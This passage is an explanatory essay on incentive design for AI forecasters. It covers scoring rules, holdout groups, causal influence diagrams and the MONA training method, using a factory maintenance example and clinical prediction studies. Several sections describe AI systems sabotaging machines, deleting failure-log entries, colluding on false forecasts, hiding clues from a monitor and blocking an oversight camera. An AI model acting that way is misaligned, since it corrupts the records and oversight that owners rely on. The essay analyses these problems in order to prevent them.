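| Deduction for each failure | A reliable record of failures | Hide failures that would cost them all money | Nothing by causing a failure, but a lot by hiding one |
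| Counterfactual oracle | A forecaster that cannot tell which forecasts stay sealed | Tell each other which ones do | A higher score by making events in the sealed cases predictable |
| Shares in the result | A reliable measure of the result | Inflate that measure | More from a better result, real or faked |
| Penalty for avoidable error | Several similar cases | Agree on a false forecast for an untried option | A lower penalty by controlling an event it cannot predict well |
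| Two competing forecasters | Forecasters with the same information | Both lie, at no cost to either | A large reward by secretly causing an event its rival thinks unlikely |

Two competing systems cannot increase their combined reward by colluding, since it is always zero. But they also lose nothing by colluding, so a small outside interest could be enough to make them do it. If both benefited from keeping the old pump, they could both describe the new one as useless and still receive zero. With three or more forecasters, cooperation can sometimes help the principal. If the principal averages the forecasts, one honest forecaster may be unable to correct the others. Hudson shows that groups restore the good result if they can coordinate to exploit anyone whose lie would lead to the wrong choice.

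Boutilier (2012) studies experts who have their own stake in a decision. If the principal knows exactly what the expert stands to gain from each choice, it can adjust the expert's pay to cancel that interest, leaving only the incentive to forecast honestly. For example, the factory could deduct a supplier's $500 commission from what it pays the supplier for advice. This is much harder with an AI system whose interests, if it has any, are unknown.

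Competition can also make sabotage more rewarding. Suppose two systems know that a machine has a 5% chance of failing. If both report this, each expects a reward of zero. If one instead forecasts certain failure and loosens a bolt to make it fail after its rival has reported 5%, it earns 0.9025. Under an ordinary Brier reward, the same sabotage would raise its expected reward by only 0.0475. If the rival knew about the plan, it would also forecast failure and the gain would disappear, so the protection again depends on both systems having the same information.

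*Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* leaves this problem open. In the discussion after the paper, a reader imagines a forecaster who bribes a presidential candidate to drop out and bets on the opponent. According to the reply, forecasters who can act in the world can make their own predictions come true, but a predictive model can, by default, only make predictions. The factory's system lost that safeguard when the managers gave it control of the machines.

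The owner could combine the two approaches by also deducting 2 from each system's reward whenever a machine fails. One system can gain at most 2 over its rival from a failure, so neither would then benefit from causing one. The deduction would also reward both systems for favouring the pump that is less likely to break, as the owner wants. But both would benefit when a failure goes unrecorded, so neither would have any reason to report the other for deleting an entry from the failure log.

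## Measuring and limiting what a predictor does

Several of these payment rules need a reliable measure of results. That is hard to get when a system acts on its own forecasts, because a failure it prevented looks the same in the data as one that was never going to happen.

### Why successful prevention looks like a bad forecast

Suppose the system flags 1,000 of the factory's 10,000 machines, and 400 of the flagged machines would fail without attention. Engineers act on the warnings and prevent 300 of those failures. Only 100 flagged machines then fail, so the share of correct warnings appears to drop from 40% to 10%, although the warnings are no less accurate. An owner who looked only at the log might switch the system off.

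When doctors successfully treat the patients a medical model rates as high risk, the model's predictions can look wrong. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, point out that models that lead to the most effective treatment may therefore look the least accurate. They suggest recording how often doctors follow a model's advice, since falling accuracy may be a good sign if doctors nearly always follow it.

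*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) reports simulations in which a model's warnings raised the share of patients who received treatment by 16 percentage points. The apparent share of correct warnings was then off by about 65%, though the model had not changed.

The same change in a model's measured performance can also mean either that the model has helped or that it has done harm. In the simple setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues studied, a model may become worse at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones after a hospital starts treating only patients with a high predicted risk. This decline means that the model has helped if the hospital used to treat nobody, and that it has done harm if the hospital used to treat everybody.

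### When the next model learns from the results

The problem gets worse when someone trains a new model on these results. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, give the example of flu. A high predicted risk leads to widespread vaccination, which makes flu rarer, and a model trained on the new data could make vaccination seem unnecessary.

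Suppose one type of machine in the factory has a 20% chance of failing without a repair and a 5% chance with one, and engineers repair any machine whose forecast chance of failure is above 10%. The first model forecasts 20%, so the engineers repair the machines, and 5% fail. The second model is trained on that year's data and forecasts 5%, so the engineers stop the repairs, and 20% fail. Liley and colleagues prove that repeated retraining can end with forecasts alternating in this way.

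It can also settle on a stable forecast, which isn't necessarily better. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) imagine a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it, and doctors who treat more intensively when the predicted risk is higher. The forecast might settle at 30%, which would be accurate only because it led doctors to treat the patient less intensively than they could have.

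### Predicting the result of a stated treatment

Prediction under intervention means estimating what would happen under a given course of action, such as the chance that a machine will fail this year if nobody repairs it. *Prediction meets causal inference* (2020) gives the example of a couple's chance of pregnancy without fertility treatment. *Prediction Under Interventions* (2024) extends the idea to other plans, such as starting a treatment now and continuing it, and develops ways to test such predictions on past records.

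The main difficulty is that the people who went without treatment are usually not typical. Some patients also start treatment after the prediction but before the outcome, which is called "treatment drop-in" (Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia, *Treatment Drop-in*, 2021). In a simulation in *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop-in* (2018), models that ignored drop-in underestimated patients' risk without treatment, so too few people would have received treatment.

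One solution is to give more weight to the untreated cases that resemble treated ones. Suppose 100 machines vibrate heavily and engineers repair 80 of them. Each of the other 20 counts as five machines, so if eight of them fail, we estimate that 40 of the 100 would have failed without repairs. This works only if the engineers' choice didn't depend on anything besides vibration that affects failure. If they skipped the machines with new bearings, the estimate is too low.

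Ansari and colleagues instead correct the model's measured performance by adding back the cases it prevented. If the factory's warnings led to 500 extra repairs, each of which lowered the chance of failure by 60 percentage points on average, they prevented about 300 failures. Adding these to the 100 that occurred gives 400 failures among the 1,000 flagged machines, which is the correct number without the warnings. In the simulations, the corrected figures stayed close to the true ones. But the method requires knowing the effect of a repair, and it assumes that the model changes outcomes only through its warnings. If the system also deleted failures from the log, the failure rate would appear much lower than it really was.

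### A holdout group and an independent count

A *holdout group* avoids most of these assumptions. The owner chooses 1,000 of the 10,000 machines at random. The system still forecasts their failures but may not act on them or edit their records, and they get only routine maintenance. Inspectors who do not rely on the log then count the failures in both groups:

| | Machines | Failures | Failure rate |
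| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holdout group | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Other machines, if they had failed at the same rate | 9,000 | 900 | 10% |
| Other machines, according to the inspectors | 9,000 | 630 | 7% |
| Other machines, according to the log | 9,000 | 360 | 4% |

The system prevented about 270 failures. The log suggests 540 because another 270 failures happened but were not recorded. A new model trained on the log would learn that 4% of machines fail, and one trained on the inspectors' figures would learn 7%. Only the holdout group shows that the risk without the system is about 10%.

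The estimate of prevented failures is rough, because chance affects how many of the 1,000 held-out machines fail. The difference between the two groups is 3 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.10 × 0.90/1,000 + 0.07 × 0.93/9,000) ≈ 0.0099

or about one percentage point. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 100 to 440 prevented failures. The number of unrecorded failures has no sampling error if the inspectors check every machine. If they could check only 900 of the 9,000, chosen at random, and found 27 unrecorded failures, the estimate would still be 270, give or take 100.

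The 270 prevented failures are also a net figure, so the system might have prevented 300 and caused 30. The figure doesn't include harm that the system shifted elsewhere, though the owner can look for this by comparing late orders in the two groups. If the system's repairs keep the engineers so busy that they neglect the held-out machines, the comparison will overstate how many failures the system prevented.

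A reward based on the difference between the groups would create a new incentive, because the system would gain whenever a held-out machine failed. So the owner must make sure the system cannot reach those machines. The owner cannot just study the machines that the system chose to leave alone, because those are mostly the ones it considered safe.

### The cost of holding cases out

If the system prevents failures in 3% of machines, holding out 1,000 machines causes about 30 extra breakdowns. At $20,000 each, these cost $600,000, minus what the repairs would have cost. Doubling the holdout group would double the extra breakdowns but narrow the margin of error only from 1.9 percentage points to 1.4.

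Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues worked out how large a holdout group should be when its purpose is to train the next model. A larger group makes that model more accurate but leaves more people without the current one. Their example is pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, they estimated that the best holdout group would be about 10,000, or 2.5%. The estimate relied partly on synthetic data, so the exact figure matters less than how small it is. In their model, the best size grows more slowly than the population, so a larger health system could hold out a smaller share of its patients.

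They argue that going without a holdout group may be unethical, because predictions then eventually get worse for everyone. That is a good argument for the population as a whole, but a holdout group doesn't help a patient who is harmed because the doctor never saw a warning.

*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) compares two real models. One gives Scottish family doctors a monthly estimate of each patient's risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year. Doctors have plenty of other information and plenty of time to act, so withholding the score from some patients would probably do little harm. The other estimates hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff. Chislett and colleagues think withholding those alerts would be indefensible even with consent, because a missed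 case could quickly kill someone and the patients are too ill to consent freely.

Consent also creates a statistical problem, since volunteers may differ from other patients. Holding out whole hospitals at random gives everyone in the same hospital the same care, but leaves some areas with worse care than others. Real uncertainty about which treatment is better usually justifies a clinical trial, but that justification disappears once doctors know that a model helps. The models whose mistakes would do the most harm are also the most dangerous to withhold.

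### Insurable interest

The rule of insurable interest tries to prevent strangers from having a reason to cause harm, whereas measurement can reveal harm only after it has happened. In the 1740s, the British Parliament restricted insurance on ships in which the buyer had no interest, after complaints that people were deliberately losing ships. It applied the rule to lives in 1774, in an Act that described policies on strangers' lives as a mischievous kind of gaming. The Act also limited the payment to the value of the buyer's interest, so a creditor owed £100 could not collect £1,000 when the debtor died.

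A system that has forecast a breakdown under the plain Brier reward is like someone who has insured a machine they don't own, because it gains if the machine breaks and bears none of the loss. The owner could refuse to reward forecasts about machines the system controls, or deduct enough reward for each failure that the system no longer gains from one.

Requiring an insurable interest does not prevent every killing for insurance money, since a husband has an insurable interest in his wife's life and some husbands have killed their wives to collect. The requirement also does not stop a predictor with a legitimate stake in low losses from hiding losses.

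### Separating the forecaster from the actor

The owner could use one system to forecast and another to order repairs. The forecaster would have no access to the machines or the log, so it could not break a machine to make its forecast come true.

This wastes some useful information. A forecaster that detects a bearing starting to grind could stop the machine at once if it had the controls. If it can only report a 70% chance of failure, the other system may not have enough information to choose a repair. Letting the forecaster explain its reasons would help, but would also give it more influence over what the other system does.

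Separation may also fail if the systems cooperate. If the owner rewards the repair system for the difference between forecast and actual failures, the forecaster can help it by exaggerating the risk, much as extra diagnoses help insurers under Medicare Advantage. Suppose 700 machines would fail without repairs and 630 fail with them. If the forecaster predicts 900 failures, the repair system gets credit for preventing 270 instead of 70. Forecasts for a holdout group would expose the exaggeration, unless the forecaster knew which machines were in it.

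The second system does not have to cooperate knowingly. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to summarise loan applications for a separate model that decided whether to approve them. The summaries were not supposed to reveal the applicant's nationality, which in this artificial dataset always determined the correct decision. The deciding model did not learn during the experiment, but the summarising model learned to influence it by describing applicants of some nationalities more favourably than others.

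### Tracing the paths from action to reward

A *causal influence diagram* is a way to find such incentives before training a system. It has one kind of node for the system's decision, another for its reward and a third for everything else that matters, with arrows from causes to effects. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple test for systems that make a single decision. The test first removes the arrows that bring the system information it has no use for. The system may have an incentive to influence anything that still has a path of arrows to the reward.

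In the factory, the system's actions can affect its reward through two paths. They can change a machine's condition, and so whether it fails and what the log records, or they can change the log directly. The system may therefore have an incentive to change both the machines and the log. If the reward is based on independent inspections instead, the second path no longer leads to the reward, as long as the inspectors don't use the log.

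Some incentives concern information rather than control. The system might benefit from a better vibration sensor because it could identify which machines to repair, even though the sensor has no effect on whether they fail.

Everitt and colleagues also apply the test to a system that answers questions, where a path runs from the answer through the state of the world to the reward. The counterfactual oracle always breaks this path, because no answer that people read can earn a reward.

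The diagram shows only that an incentive is possible, not its strength or direction. A careful repair and a loosened bolt appear in it as the same path through the machine's condition. The test also assumes that the system is perfectly rational and the diagram is correct. If the owner forgets that the system can email the inspectors, the diagram will not include that path.

### Removing a path from the objective

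The owner might want to reward only some of an action's effects. *Path-specific objectives*, which Farquhar, Carey and Everitt developed in a 2022 paper, do this by calculating the reward as if the action had no effect along certain paths.

In a related proposal, a website chooses posts to maximise the clicks it would get if the posts did not change anyone's opinions, rather than the clicks it actually expects. A reader's reply to *Counterfactual control incentives*, a critique of this proposal, gives an example with five posts in a row. A user clicks on each cat post with a probability of 50% and leaves otherwise. The first panda post has only a 40% chance of a click, but a user who clicks on it becomes fond of pandas and clicks on all the rest. Five panda posts therefore earn 2.0 clicks on average, and five cat posts earn 0.97. Ignoring the change in taste, as the proposal requires, lowers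 the panda figure to 0.66, so the website shows cats.

This removes the incentive to change opinions, but opinions may still change as a side effect. For example, if every available post is about pandas, users will see pandas whatever the objective is, and their opinions may change as a result.

*Counterfactual control incentives*, by Armstrong and Gorman, describes a more serious problem. In its example, a game company's AI system matches new players with stronger opponents so that the new players will buy the opponents' weapons. Losing to an opponent with an expensive mace makes a player think maces are better and also teaches them how to use one. The company tells the system to ignore the change in opinion. But in the system's data, the changes in opinion and skill always happen together, so it can attribute the purchase entirely to the new skill and keep promoting the mace.

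The factory owner could have the same difficulty if they wanted to reward the system for repairing machines but not for slowing them down. If the system always slows a machine after repairing it, the owner cannot tell from the data how much each action reduced the risk. The owner would need data on some machines that were repaired but not slowed.

### Rewarding actions by an overseer's forecast

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to choose actions that lead to high rewards later. Farquhar and colleagues' method, *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval* (MONA), instead trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be, so its later results don't affect the reward. This resembles the earlier factory example, in which the system gets credit for whatever an engineer expects a repair to save.

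This removes the incentive for schemes that take several steps. A system that disables a sensor today so that a breakdown next week goes unrecorded gains nothing unless the overseer approves of disabling the sensor. Farquhar and colleagues compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings:

| Task | What ordinary training produced | What MONA produced |
| --- | --- | --- |
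| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Very easy tests, and programs that passed them but often did not work | Lower scores on the model's own tests, but better programs |
| Summarise a loan application without the nationality, then decide on it | Summaries with hidden clues to nationality, and more correct decisions than should have been possible without it | About the best decisions possible without using nationality |
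| Push one block into a hole while a camera watches | A block in front of the camera, so that the system could score twice | One block in the hole, with the camera left alone |

The first two experiments used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the third used a simple simulated grid. In the loan experiment, a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the clues were too subtle for it to detect. To confirm that the ordinary model was using them, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on the applications. The ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not.

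The camera experiment is the most similar to the factory case, because the system gains by hiding what it has done. It also shows how much the method depends on the overseer's foresight. When Farquhar and colleagues added errors to the overseer's judgements, the system performed the task less reliably. Letting it plan a few steps ahead made up for this, but when it planned too far ahead, it interfered with the camera again. Even with quite inaccurate judgements, there was a range of planning lengths at which it did the task properly and left the camera alone.

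The overseer's approval must not depend on what happens. In the experiment with the frozen loan model, Farquhar and colleagues approved each summary according to the decision it led to, and the hidden clues returned. They warn that a prediction market used as the overseer could cause the same problem. Traders might notice the clues and correctly predict a high score, which would reward the model for including them.

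MONA does not prevent cheating in a single step. If deleting a log entry or misleading the engineer about a repair immediately raises the reward, the system still has a reason to do it. MONA can also block good ideas that the overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. They wrote in January 2025 that the systems of the time probably did not need MONA, and recommended better monitoring first.

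The factory's owner could use the holdout group to check whether the repairs that the engineer approves really prevent failures.
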